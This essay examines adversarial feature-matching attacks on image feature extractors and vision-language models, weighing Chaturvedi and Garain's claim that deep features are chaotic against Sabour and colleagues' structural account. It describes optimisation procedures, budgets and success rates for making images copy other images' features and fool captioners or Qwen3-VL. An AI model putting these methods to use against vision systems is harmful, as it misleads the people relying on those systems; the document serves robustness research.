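# Whether deep image features are chaotic: what it shows that one image can be nudged to copy the features of any other

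## Image features and what it means to copy them

A feature extractor is the part of a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's features (many papers write "representation" or "embedding"). The rest of the system uses the features, not the pixels, for tasks such as naming an object or writing a caption. Features are useful because similar pictures tend to have similar features. Photographs of two different dogs may differ at almost every pixel, but a good extractor gives them features that are closer to each other than to those of a teapot.

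Deliberate manipulation upsets this arrangement. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, made changes to photographs that were too small for a person to notice but gave them nearly the same features as unrelated photographs. Chaturvedi and Garain (2019), in *Mimic and Fool*, did something similar and took it as a sign that feature extractors are "very chaotic in nature". Others blame the networks' layered structure, extreme sensitivity in certain directions, too much invariance (different images getting the same features), or the usual way of training networks. If features are chaotic, closeness between two feature lists is poor evidence that the images are alike, but if the problem comes from training, a different kind of training might fix it.

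### From pixels to features

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. CaffeNet, the image classifier Sabour and colleagues used for most of their work, takes in 227 by 227 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 154,587 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, commonly replacing every negative result with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the labels at the end come out right.

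The output of any layer in the network can be used as features. CaffeNet's second convolutional layer (one that applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image) outputs 186,624 numbers, more than the image itself contains. The last pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value from each small neighbourhood, outputs 9,216, and FC7, the last layer before the class scores, outputs 4,096. "The features of an image" therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified network and layer, and a result at one layer may not hold at another.

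Features carry different information at different depths. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, reconstructed pictures from the features of successive layers and found that invariance increases gradually with depth. Newer networks follow a similar pattern. *QwenVLConnector* (2026) treats the first 16 blocks of a medical chatbot's 32-block image encoder as carrying mostly edges and texture, and the last 16 as carrying mostly meaning.

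People who build captioning and question-answering systems usually reuse a feature extractor that someone else has trained. Chaturvedi and Garain explain that the features an image classifier learns are also useful for other visual tasks, so reusing them is better than learning new ones from scratch. In Show and Tell, one of the captioning systems they studied, the classifier Inception-v3 reduces a photograph of 268,203 numbers to 2,048 features, and a second network writes a sentence from those features alone.

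Most current systems keep this division, with a large language model in place of the sentence writer. *Vision Inference Former* (2026) calls the chain of image encoder, connector and language model the prevalent design. In this design, the features form a sequence of vectors instead of a single vector. Many builders freeze the encoder, meaning they do not change its weights. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025), a survey, says that the encoder's features already correspond to concepts from language and that freezing preserves what the encoder has learned.

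In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to very large models. They froze the image encoder of Kimi K2.6, with some 400 million weights, and the language model GLM-5.2, with 743 billion, and trained only a connector of 50 million weights between them. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, the combination scored 56.8%, against 42.3% when the same model got the questions without the images. They also found that concepts such as "dog" were already present in the connector's output, before the language model's layers. A linear test on that output separated object from background with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the language model's 78 layers raised this score by at most 0.03.

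Some models, however, take in images without a separate encoder. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) lists Gemma4-12B and Inkling among them. These models still have layers, and therefore features, but no built-in boundary between encoder and language model at which to read the features.

Where the boundary exists, it is a weak point, because everything downstream must treat two images with identical features the same way, whatever the task. Chaturvedi and Garain built their method on this fact. If the features are only nearly identical, the outputs may differ, by an amount that depends on how sensitive the later parts of the system are to the remaining difference.

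### Distances and budgets

Call the image that someone changes the source image, x, and the image whose features it should copy the target image, t. The extractor is f, and the change is d, a list of numbers as long as the image. The changed image is x + d; once the procedure has finished it is the matched image. (Vocabulary varies: Sabour and colleagues call the target the "guide", while Chaturvedi and Garain call it the "original".)

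Feature distance is usually straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to thousands. It is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in the two feature lists, usually written ‖f(x + d) − f(t)‖.

The raw figure means little by itself, since one layer's features may run from 0 to 1 and another's into the hundreds. Chaturvedi and Garain divide the squared distance by the number of features, which corrects for the length of the list but not for its scale. Mahendran and Vedaldi divide it by the squared length of the target's own feature vector. For judging a copy, the handiest yardstick is the distance ratio that Sabour and colleagues report:

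distance ratio = ‖f(x + d) − f(t)‖ / ‖f(x) − f(t)‖

The distance from the matched image's features to the target's, divided by the distance from the source's features to the target's, is 1 before any change and would be 0 for a perfect copy. If this ratio is below 0.5, the matched image's features must be nearer to the target's than to the source's, because their distances to the two must add up to at least the distance between the source's and target's features.

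The change needs a limit too. Without one the task is trivial, since d could replace the source with the target. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways. Under a per-pixel cap (the L∞ norm), no single value can change by more than some amount ε. Euclidean length (the L2 norm) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so limiting it restricts the total but still lets one pixel change a great deal. Sabour and colleagues mostly used a cap of 10 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. They thought a cap matched human perception better than Euclidean length, but acknowledged that there are better measures than either.

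The two measures can give different impressions of the same change. If every one of CaffeNet's 154,587 input values moves by 10, the Euclidean length of the change is about 3,900. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives a length of only 255, though a sharp-eyed viewer might spot the dot. Two photographs that differ by 80 levels at every value are about 31,000 apart. A change that hardly anyone would notice can therefore be an eighth as long as the distance between two unrelated pictures, so it is safe to call such changes imperceptible but not tiny.

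### The search for a matching image

Feature matching then fits on one line:

minimise ‖f(x + d) − f(t)‖² over all d with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every entry i

The matched image must also stay valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the objective in nearly the same form.

Because f is a long chain of non-linear steps, no formula gives the best d, so the computer searches for it. The search starts with d at zero. The computer runs the image through the extractor and subtracts the target's features to get the error, e = f(x + d) − f(t). Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes weight adjustments during training, then computes how fast the squared error changes with each pixel value. This gradient is 2Jᵀe, where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of how fast each feature changes with each pixel value.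 The computer moves every pixel value a short way in the direction that lowers the error, pulls back any value that has gone past the cap or left the 0-to-255 range, and repeats. Wiyatno and colleagues describe this cycle for attacks on labels, and the same cycle works here with the feature distance in place of the classifier's loss.

Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a standard optimiser that handles a limit on each value directly. Chaturvedi and Garain used Adam, a common choice for training networks, and set no limit in their captioning and question-answering experiments. They kept the matched image near the source by taking small steps and stopping after 300 to 500 of them. Because they measured the size of their changes afterwards instead of fixing it beforehand, their results are harder to compare with work that set a limit.

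A successful search shows that a match exists, and anyone with the same extractor can check it by running the matched image through the extractor and measuring the distance. A failed search is much weaker evidence that no match exists, because the optimiser may have missed a better d. The search requires the extractor's weights, but no knowledge of the captioner or language model that uses its features.

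### Changing a label is easier

Feature matching grew out of a simpler manipulation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a classifier give an image a wrong label of their choosing. Their search minimised

c·|d| + loss(x + d, wrong label)

where the loss is low when the classifier assigns the wrong label with confidence, and c sets the price of a larger change. They then searched over c for a small change that still did the job. On AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of 2012, the distortion averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 2 levels out of 255. Among their examples are photographs of quite different things that AlexNet, after the change, labelled "ostrich".

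Random noise has a much weaker effect. On images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, while optimised changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Still, producing a wrong label is a modest goal. Each label covers a large region of feature space, perhaps an unbounded one, as Sabour and colleagues point out, and the change only has to move the features across the nearest border. They can end up just past it, where the features of real photographs seldom fall. Copying the FC7 features of a particular photograph means reaching a single point, so the same small change has to bring 4,096 numbers close to prescribed values at once.

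This difference bears on the best-known sentence of the 2013 paper, that networks learn mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent". This is true of labels but unremarkable, because any classifier with two labels has a border between them, and images on either side of it can be arbitrarily close together. Features change continuously, because the network computes them by multiplying, adding and replacing negatives with zero, which are all continuous operations. Szegedy and colleagues themselves derive an upper limit on how steeply the features can change. If layer k stretches the distance between two inputs by at most a factor Lₖ, the whole network stretches it by at most the product L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K.

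For AlexNet, the paper gives ceilings of between 2.75 and 11 per layer. Their product up to the last layer before the class scores, leaving out the normalisation layers, is roughly 200,000. The mapping is therefore continuous, but the bound allows slopes so steep that a small change in the image could change the features greatly. Such slopes may not occur in practice. The paper notes that large ceilings do not show that adversarial images exist, although small ones would rule them out.

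Szegedy and colleagues end with the conjecture that misclassified images may be very rare and yet lie near virtually every ordinary image, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. This also has to be read loosely, because continuity rules out the strict version. If an image's top score leads by a clear margin, there is some small ball around the image in which the label cannot change.

### Copying without learning

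The effect also occurs with the image descriptors that engineers designed by hand before neural networks took over. One of the most popular was HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), which counts how often edges of each orientation occur in each small cell of the image. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) altered one image until it had the same HOG description as another but still looked like itself.

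Mahendran and Vedaldi later summarised this work as making any two images "look nearly identical in SIFT space", which claims more than the original abstract. The descriptor was HOG, a close relative of SIFT, and the method worked when the patches from which HOG takes its counts barely overlapped. Success fell as the overlap grew, presumably because each shared pixel then had to satisfy several patches at once. HOG is normally used with overlap. LIMSWiki's *Histogram of oriented gradients* lists overlapping contrast normalisation, used to improve accuracy, as one of its defining traits. The 2011 result therefore shows that copying does not require learned features, but it does so for a descriptor that is less constrained than the one people normally use.

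Mahendran and Vedaldi also noticed that one can recover the original picture rather well from HOG, SIFT and the early layers of a network. These features therefore seem to determine the image, so it is puzzling that an unrelated picture can share them. They suggest that the copies depend on carefully constructed noise that is very unlikely to appear in a natural image. Inversion looks for a natural-looking picture with the given features, whereas feature matching accepts any picture within the budget.

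### Reach, smoothness and invariance

A good copy is direct evidence for only one of the three properties of an extractor that readers might infer from it, which is reach. Reach is whether a given source image can be changed, within a given budget, so that its features come close to those of any chosen target.

Smoothness is a different property. It concerns whether small changes to an image make only small changes to its features, and whether the response at one image resembles the response at its neighbours. A copy does set a minimum on how steep the extractor is, since a small change to the image produced a large change in its features. But a steep extractor can still be regular. For example, an extractor that only multiplies the image by a fixed matrix with fewer rows than columns has the same slope everywhere. If the rows are independent and the matrix stretches strongly enough, a small,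 well-chosen change to the image will still move the features to any target.

An extractor should be invariant to some changes and not to others. A dog in sunshine and the same dog in shade should get nearly the same features, but a dog and a car should not. A matched image clearly shows invariance in the wrong place, because it looks nothing like the target but shares its features. It is not evidence about how the extractor handles ordinary changes of light or viewpoint, which it may handle very well. A smooth extractor can still have this fault. One that gave every image the same features would be perfectly smooth, but its features would be worthless because every image would already match every target.

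## The view that deep features are chaotic

Chaturvedi and Garain originally wanted one attack that would mislead any system that reuses an existing feature extractor, whatever its task. Their claim about chaos came from a variant of this attack, in which they altered a single photograph of food to copy the features of one unrelated picture after another.

### Starting from a blank image

The basic attack, Mimic and Fool, starts with an image whose values are all zero and adjusts it to match the target's features. The objective includes nothing about how the image looks, so the target itself would be a perfect solution. Chaturvedi and Garain thought the search was highly unlikely to end at the target, because convolutional networks discard so much spatial detail, and they were right. They compared the matched images with their targets using SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for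 identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average scores were all below 0.001.

They drew 1,000 random photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with captions, to use as targets, and tried three systems. Show and Tell generates captions from the features of Inception-v3. Show Attend and Tell, another captioner, uses features from a convolutional layer of the classifier VGG16, arranged in a 14 by 14 grid with 512 numbers at each position. N2NMN answers questions about a photograph and uses ResNet-152, a much deeper classifier. They tested it on VQA v2.0, a public set of questions about images, using the 5,208 questions about the same 1,000 photographs.

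An attack counted as a success only if the system gave the matched image exactly the same caption or answer as the target. By this test, Mimic and Fool succeeded for 74.0% of the targets with Show and Tell and 81.0% with Show Attend and Tell. For N2NMN, the journal version by Chaturvedi and Garain reports success on 87.1% of the questions, down from 89.6% in an earlier version.

One matched image often produced the same answers as its target to several questions. The supplementary material for *Mimic and Fool* includes a matched image for which N2NMN answers "pepsi" to a question about the brand of a drink, "nokia" to one about the writing on a phone, and "no" to one about whether the phone is a smartphone. N2NMN gives the same three answers for the target. The search used none of these questions, so the information must have come through the features.

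Blank starting points still work on much newer extractors. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white canvas, tried random changes to single colour values and kept each change that brought the features closer to a chosen target. This method does not need the extractor's weights. After 50,000 tries it had altered well under 1% of the values. With CLIP, which places images and text in a shared feature space, the canvas then matched its intended caption better than any of 999 others in 94.1% of cases. The figure was 85.8% for DINOv3, an extractor trained on images alone, where each target was the average of the features of 50 photographs of one class. The same number of random edits did barely better than chance.

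But these results provide little evidence about smoothness. A nearly blank canvas that an extractor ranks as a spaniel is evidence that the extractor ignores a great deal, but not that a small change to a photograph can greatly alter its features. To show that, the search has to start from a photograph and stay near it.

### One photograph, a thousand targets

The One Image Many Outputs variant does this. Chaturvedi and Garain used one randomly chosen MSCOCO photograph as the source image throughout. Show and Tell captions it "a plastic container filled with lots of food", and Show Attend and Tell captions it as a tray of different foods. To keep the matched images close to the source, they halved the learning rate, which governs the size of each step, and cut the number of steps from 1,000 to 300 for Inception-v3 and 500 for VGG16. The search took less than 8 seconds per target for either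 captioner.

It succeeded for 56.9% of the targets with Show and Tell and 50.3% with Show Attend and Tell, and for 72.8% of the questions with N2NMN. These rates are remarkable, though lower than from a blank image because, as they explain, the shorter and slower search allows less noise. One altered copy of the food photograph gets the caption "a herd of zebra standing on top of a lush green field", and another gets "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard". For a third, N2NMN gives the same answers as for the target: there is one bus, its number is 22 and its bumper is yellow.

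Many of the failures came close. Chaturvedi and Garain scored them with BLEU and METEOR, two standard measures of sentence similarity, and found high scores. BLEU is roughly the fraction of words and short word sequences that two sentences share, while METEOR also gives credit for synonyms and different forms of a word (Devlin, Cheng and colleagues, *Language Models for Image Captioning*, 2015).

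The supplementary material has a typical case. The target's caption was "a car driving down a road with a herd of cattle", and the matched image's was "a car driving down a road next to a herd of cattle". Ten of the second caption's twelve words also occur in the first, and the meaning is the same, but it counts as a failure. Other failures get important content wrong. Where the target showed a person holding a doughnut, Show Attend and Tell's caption mentioned a hot dog.

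### From copying to chaos

Chaturvedi and Garain write in one place that the result suggests feature extractors are chaotic, and in another that it shows they are. They do not define "chaotic", so the reader has to reconstruct the argument.

The strongest argument for this view might start with all the images that differ from the food photograph by no more than the attack changed it. If these all look like the same plate of food, yet some have the features of a herd of zebra, a surfer or about half of 1,000 photographs picked at random, then the extractor gives nearly identical pictures features as different as those of unrelated photographs. This resembles chaos in the weather, where two states of the atmosphere that no instrument could tell apart develop into different weather. The experiment's design also supports the argument, because the starting photograph never changes, so lucky pairings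 of similar pictures cannot explain the result. A quirk of one network cannot explain it either, because three quite different extractors were all vulnerable to the attack.

The success rates do not establish everything the argument depends on. The changes must also be small, the features must end up close to the target's and not just close enough to produce the same caption, and the food photograph must be typical of photographs in general. Even if all of this holds, someone still has to show that an extractor that behaves this way is chaotic.

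### How large the changes were

Chaturvedi and Garain describe their changes as "minimal" and, at one point, as "imperceptible". They also measured them, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale in decibels on which a higher figure means less noise:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS)

RMS is the root-mean-square change: square the change at every pixel value, take the average, then take the square root. It is a reasonable measure of the typical change, in grey levels out of 255. Solving for it gives

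RMS = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

The average PSNR for Show and Tell was 23.8 dB, which converts to 255 / 10^(23.8/20), or about 16.5 grey levels. The table gives the same conversion for the other systems. Its last column covers attacks that other researchers designed for each system, which Chaturvedi and Garain ran from the same food photograph.

| System and extractor | Success from blank image | Success from food photograph | PSNR (food photograph) | Typical change, in grey levels | Typical change in task-specific attacks |
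|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show and Tell, Inception-v3 | 74.0% | 56.9% | 23.8 dB | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Show Attend and Tell, VGG16 | 81.0% | 50.3% | 26.1 dB | 12.6 | 2.0 and 2.4 |
| N2NMN, ResNet-152 | 87.1% | 72.8% | 27.6 dB | 10.6 | 5.2 |

These changes are not minimal by the standards of the field. Sabour and colleagues mostly capped changes at 10 levels, which means the RMS cannot exceed 10 and the PSNR cannot fall below 20 · log₁₀(25.5), or 28.1 dB. All three average PSNRs in the table are lower, so the average matched image must exceed the 10-level cap. For Inception-v3, it must exceed even a cap of 16.

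A typical change of 16.5 levels is also about a fifth of the distance between two photographs that differ by 80 levels at every value. The altered photograph still looks like food, and when Chaturvedi and Garain gave one captioner the images they had made for the other, its captions were nearly always about food. So the changes do not hide the subject, but the figures do not support calling them "imperceptible".

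The contrast is sharpest for Show and Tell. The task-specific attack there is Show-and-Fool, from *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). It averaged 52.5 dB, a change of about 0.6 grey levels, which is some 27 times less than the food photograph needed. The paper's own experiments found similarly small changes, with an average Euclidean length of 2.213 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1. Over the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 input, that is a typical change of about 0.5 grey levels.

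One Image Many Outputs used 16.5 levels of noise to copy features, 27 times as much as Show-and-Fool used to force a caption, but a more careful search might need much less. Show-and-Fool includes the squared size of the change in its objective and searches for the caption weight that succeeds with the least distortion, while One Image Many Outputs has no penalty on size. Chaturvedi and Garain add two further reasons for the gap. An attack on a known captioner can exploit weaknesses in the part that writes the sentence as well as in the extractor, and it can stop as soon as the desired output appears. Their own search targets only the extractor and runs for a set number of steps. It was also much faster, taking 7.6 seconds per image against 178 for Show-and-Fool.

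Later work suggests that it would. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, matched features in Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, under strict caps on how much each pixel could change. They aligned each piece of visual information that the language model receives with the piece at the same position in the target. An attempt counted as a success only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the source was. Attempts succeeded for 8.7% of image pairs at a cap of 2 levels, 38.2% at 4, 64.4% at 8 and 72% at 16.

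A cap of 4 limits the typical change to at most 4 levels, about a quarter of the change made to the food photograph for Inception-v3. So "minimal" describes some of the newer results fairly well, though it did not fit the 2019 experiment. It does not describe all of the newer results, since most pairs failed at 4 levels and more than a quarter still failed at 16. How much of the feature space a search can reach depends heavily on the cap.

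### What an identical caption is worth

Chaturvedi and Garain's search works entirely by reducing the distance between two images' features, but they don't report any of these distances. They report how often the outputs agree, and outputs can agree even when the features are some way apart.

The clearest example is Show-and-Fool, in which Chen and colleagues obtained word-for-word identical captions for 95.8% of their images without trying to match any features. Their search adjusted the picture until the captioner gave each word of the desired sentence the highest score, and any features that had this effect would do. One Image Many Outputs gives stronger evidence that features can be matched, because its search targeted the features and never used the caption. An identical caption is therefore a sign that the features did come close, though it doesn't show how close.

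In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, a successful output could still be far from its target in feature space. With DINOv3, the median canvas reached a cosine similarity of 0.637 to its target, where 1 means the same direction in feature space, up from −0.034 for the blank canvas. Because the feature vectors all have length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of about 0.85 and 1.44. The distance ratio was therefore roughly 0.6, so most of the original distance remained, even though the target usually ranked first among 1,000. The ranking alone would suggest a much closer copy. However, the distance ratio makes the copies look somewhat worse than they are, because real photographs of the class get no closer to these averaged targets.

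Traces of the source image can also survive a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues changed a picture of a dog so that Qwen3-VL described a tabby cat, but the description placed the cat on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's picture. Something similar may have happened in one example from the supplementary material for *Mimic and Fool*. Show and Tell gave an altered food photograph the target's caption, "a group of people standing next to each other", but its second- and third-ranked captions described the people eating food and eating pizza. The food may have come from the source image, or the target may have shown people at a meal.

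The obvious reply is that an exact match is a very demanding test. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas the captions a system could produce are, as Chen and colleagues put it, "almost infinite" in number. They also tried a cheaper route, using two standard attacks to change the label that Inception-v3 gives an image and then passing the image to Show and Tell. The attacks changed the label every time. Yet even under a lenient test, in which a single word for the new label or for some broader category was enough, the caption followed in only 22.4% of cases for one attack and 34.5% for the other. Changing the label is evidently not enough to carry a whole sentence across, and One Image Many Outputs carried one across more than half the time. (The comparison flatters it somewhat, since the label attacks made typical changes of only about 0.7 and 3.8 grey levels.)

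An altered photograph can also copy its target well and still get a different caption. Chen and colleagues gave the same unaltered photographs to Show and Tell and Show Attend and Tell, and the two systems' captions had a BLEU score of only 0.649 even when counting single words. Competent descriptions of the same picture often differ, so the success rates probably understate how often the altered food photograph came to resemble its target in the ways that affect captioning.

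In practice, though, captioners use far fewer sentences than they could, and a sentence like "a close up of a plate of food" covers a great many pictures. Devlin and colleagues ran a captioner of the same general type on 20,244 photographs and got only about 6,700 different captions, of which 60.3% had already occurred in the training data. *Show and Tell* (2016), a paper on the Show and Tell system's performance in a captioning competition, reports that 80% of the system's top captions come straight from the training set.

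Shared captions hardly affect whether the matches could be luck. Even if one photograph in a hundred had a given caption, chance would explain a success rate of 1%, not 50%. They matter more for judging how closely the features match, because each stock sentence covers a whole region of feature space, and an image that lands anywhere in that region gets a perfect score.

The answers from N2NMN are even weaker evidence. Many of the questions, such as whether any clouds are visible, have yes-or-no answers, so a system can give the same answer for two unrelated pictures. The 72.8% is therefore not directly comparable with the figures for the captioners, and it does not show that ResNet-152 is the easiest of the three extractors to manipulate.

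### One starting photograph

With a thousand targets and a success rate near 57%, the margin of error from the choice of targets is about 3 percentage points either way. But the estimate covers only images close to one photograph, of a tray of assorted food full of edges, colours and textures. An extractor might respond more or less strongly to small changes in that photograph than in a picture of an empty sky, and the experiment doesn't show which.

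Other researchers have filled some of this gap, and their results suggest that the food photograph was probably not unusual. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) uses a photograph of a parachute as the source and ImageBind as the extractor. "Visually invisible changes" gave the photograph the average features of each of four unrelated classes: a fish, a breed of dog, a cassette player and a chain saw. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) claims more generally that unnoticeable changes can make an image's features match any chosen ones. Zhang and colleagues used 469 pairs of source and target images and found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different image encoder.

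### Whether sensitivity amounts to chaos

Even if small changes to most photographs can bring their features close to those of most others, it doesn't follow that the features are chaotic. An extractor that only multiplies the image by a suitable fixed matrix has the same property, and it is linear, which is far from chaotic.

The comparison with weather is also flawed because almost any small disturbance of the atmosphere will eventually alter the forecast, whereas the altered food photographs came from a deliberate search. Random noise is much less effective at misleading a network, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits. The existence of a few nearby images with wildly different features therefore doesn't show that most images near a photograph have them.

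Even the ease of the search tells against the idea. Chaturvedi and Garain needed only a few hundred small steps down the slope of the feature distance. Such a search works only if the slope at one point is a fair guide to what happens a little further on. In a landscape where the slope changed erratically from one step to the next, the search would have lost its way. That is evidence of order only along the paths the search took, but those are the same paths that supply the evidence for chaos. (Mathematicians have stricter definitions of chaos, which a network might or might not meet for other reasons.)

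The abstract of Chaturvedi's later doctoral thesis, *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Systems* (2022), attributes the attack's success to the information that a convolutional network loses in turning pixels into features, and does not mention chaos. This loss cannot be the full explanation either, because the attack also worked on i-RevNet, a network whose features preserve all the information in the image.

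## The view that network structure makes copying possible

Four years before Chaturvedi and Garain called feature extractors chaotic, Sabour and colleagues asked whether copying depends on a network's training or on its structure. Structure here means the number of layers, their sizes and the operation each one performs, but not the values of the weights. Sabour and colleagues were able to copy features in an untrained network with random weights, and suggested that the network's structure may be one significant factor.

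### Twenty photographs and thousands of targets

Most of their evidence comes from CaffeNet. They chose 20 source photographs: five each from the training, validation and test images of ILSVRC, a contest in which classifiers sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and five more picked by hand for variety. Combining these with targets from all 1,000 classes gave over 20,000 pairs for the late layer FC7. For layers with more features, they used 2,000 pairs to save computing time. Twenty sources are not many, but they are much better evidence that copying does not need a lucky starting point than one photograph of a plate of food.

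With a cap of 10 levels out of 255, the distance ratio at FC7 averaged 0.12, so the search removed 88% of the distance between source and target. At a cap of 5 the average was 0.32, and the ratio stayed above 0.8 in only 0.1% of pairs. Early layers were much harder to copy. At Conv2, the second convolutional layer, the ratio was 0.66 at a cap of 10 and still 0.45 at a cap of 25.

A matched image's features become more like the target's as it passes through the network. Sabour and colleagues compared which units were active (had nonzero output) for the source and the matched image. Of the units active for either image, 78% were active for both at the first convolutional layer, 60% at the third, 33% at the fifth and 12% at FC7. Images altered only to change the label shared more active units with the source, 94% at the first layer and 39% at FC7. Pictures reconstructed from a matched image's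 early-layer features look like the source, while those reconstructed from its late-layer features look like the target.

The predicted class nearly always followed the features. In 100 random pairs, CaffeNet never gave the matched image the source's class and gave it the target's in 95% of cases. The figure was between 97% and 100% for five other networks, including GoogLeNet, a deeper design, and a version of AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. (The images often misled networks other than the one they were made for, but usually not into choosing the target's class.)

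The matched images also had mostly the same nearest neighbours as their targets. For each pair, Sabour and colleagues compared the three images whose features were closest to the target's with the three closest to the matched image's, leaving out the target itself. In CaffeNet the two sets were identical in 71% of pairs and shared at least two images in 95%. The Places205 network had the highest figures, 91% and 100%. The matched images' features had also moved far from the source's. Only 8% of the matched images were closer to their source than two images of the source's class are to each other on average.

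These results supply the distances missing from the 2019 experiment, which measured captions and answers. At least at FC7, the features do come close to the target's.

### Whether the copied features look natural

An image can fool a classifier and still have very odd features. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) compared the features of ordinary photographs with those of images altered to change their label and found substantial differences at every level of the network. Sabour and colleagues thought their matched images did not have such odd features, and devised two tests to check.

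Both tests take the target's 20 nearest neighbours in feature space and pick 15 at random as reference points. One test fits a flat surface through the target, along the directions in which the reference points vary most, with a bell-shaped probability distribution around it. It then computes how probable the matched image's features are under this model. For comparison, it also scores the five remaining neighbours and more distant ones, from the 41st to the 50th nearest.

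The other test uses angles and does not assume a flat surface. If a is the matched image's features, b the target's and rᵢ one of the reference points, the score is

average over i of (rᵢ − a)·(rᵢ − b) / (‖rᵢ − a‖ ‖rᵢ − b‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle at rᵢ between the directions to a and b. The score is 1 if the matched image has exactly the target's features, and it tends to be lower for points away from the group.

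The matched images passed both tests, at FC7 and at the last pooling layer. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the copied features are "inliers", indistinguishable from the features of real photographs. The results were similar whether or not the network had trained on the target images. The researchers took this as a sign that copying reflects the features themselves rather than a failure to generalise to new pictures.

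But the tests add less than they seem to, because the search had already put the matched image close to the target. Suppose the matched image is half as far from the target as a reference point is. The angle at the reference point then cannot exceed 30 degrees, so its cosine is at least 0.87, whatever direction the remaining error takes. If a real neighbour, the target and the reference point are all equally far apart, the cosine is only 0.5. The target's features plus a little random noise would therefore pass easily. Sabour and colleagues report that the matched image was usually much closer to the target than images of the same class are to their nearest neighbours.

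The probability test has a similar weakness. Its model is centred on the target, so the target gets the highest score and anything close enough to it scores well. Fifteen reference points can determine at most 14 directions of variation in FC7's 4,096 dimensions, so even a real neighbour probably lies mostly outside the fitted surface. If so, the score depends mainly on distance.

Sabour and colleagues showed that images altered to change a label do badly on the probability test, so images can fail it. But those images were not close to any natural neighbour to begin with, so distance alone could explain the difference. A better control would be a point the same distance from the target in a random direction. The tests still make it unlikely that the remaining error is highly abnormal, which matters to anyone hoping to detect matched images by looking for strange features.

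### A linear stand-in for the network

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that label changes are possible because networks are too linear. In a linear system, thousands of tiny changes that all push the same way add up. If this also explained copying, replacing the extractor with a linear approximation should make little difference.

Sabour and colleagues tested whether linearity explains copying at FC7. They replaced f(x + d) with its linear approximation f(x) + Jd, where J is the Jacobian at the source image x, and searched for the best change d under the same cap. The resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the target, whatever the cap, whereas the ordinary search got to 12% at a cap of 10. They concluded that linearity may not explain copying.

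This is good evidence that CaffeNet's slope at the source image is a poor guide to its behaviour several levels away. A likely reason is that a network that replaces negatives with zero behaves linearly only while the same units stay active, and the figures for active units show that a matched image switches most of them by FC7. An extractor that multiplies the image by a fixed matrix, the simplest counterexample to the claim about chaos, is therefore not a realistic model of the trained network over the whole budget.

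The features still change regularly enough that the ordinary search, which recalculates the slope at each step, gets most of the way to the target.

### Networks with random weights

Sabour and colleagues tested the role of structure most directly by replacing CaffeNet's learned weights with random ones. They drew ordinary random weights from the distribution that CaffeNet's training starts from. They also made an orthonormal version, in which a layer's weights form vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, so the layer does not favour some directions over others. The table gives the average distance ratios at a cap of 10, with a rough estimate in the last column for comparison.

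| Layer | Number of features | Trained | Orthonormal random | Ordinary random | Estimate for a random linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 186,624 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Norm2 | 43,264 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

At FC7, orthonormal random weights allowed copies as close as the trained network did, so copying does not require training on photographs. Compared with ordinary random weights, though, training made copying easier under a tight cap. With the random weights from which CaffeNet's training starts, copies ended up about twice as far from the target as in the trained network, with a ratio of 0.26 against 0.12. At a cap of 5 the ratios were 0.52 and 0.32, and by a cap of 20 they were almost equal.

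The last column shows how much one could expect from the number of features alone. Imagine an extractor that multiplies the image's n pixel values by a random matrix to give m features, and suppose that the source and target differ by 80 levels at every value. If m is smaller than n, the extractor is blind to most changes. To copy the target, the search only has to reproduce the part of the difference that affects the features, and the length of this part is about √(m/n) times the whole. For FC7 that is

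√(4,096 / 154,587) ≈ 0.16

so the typical change needed is 0.16 × 80, or 13 levels. A cap of 10 allows at most 10/13 of this and leaves a ratio of about 0.23. At Conv2, which has more features than the image has pixel values, there is nothing to ignore. The change would have to cover the full 80 levels, and a cap of 10 leaves a ratio of 0.88.

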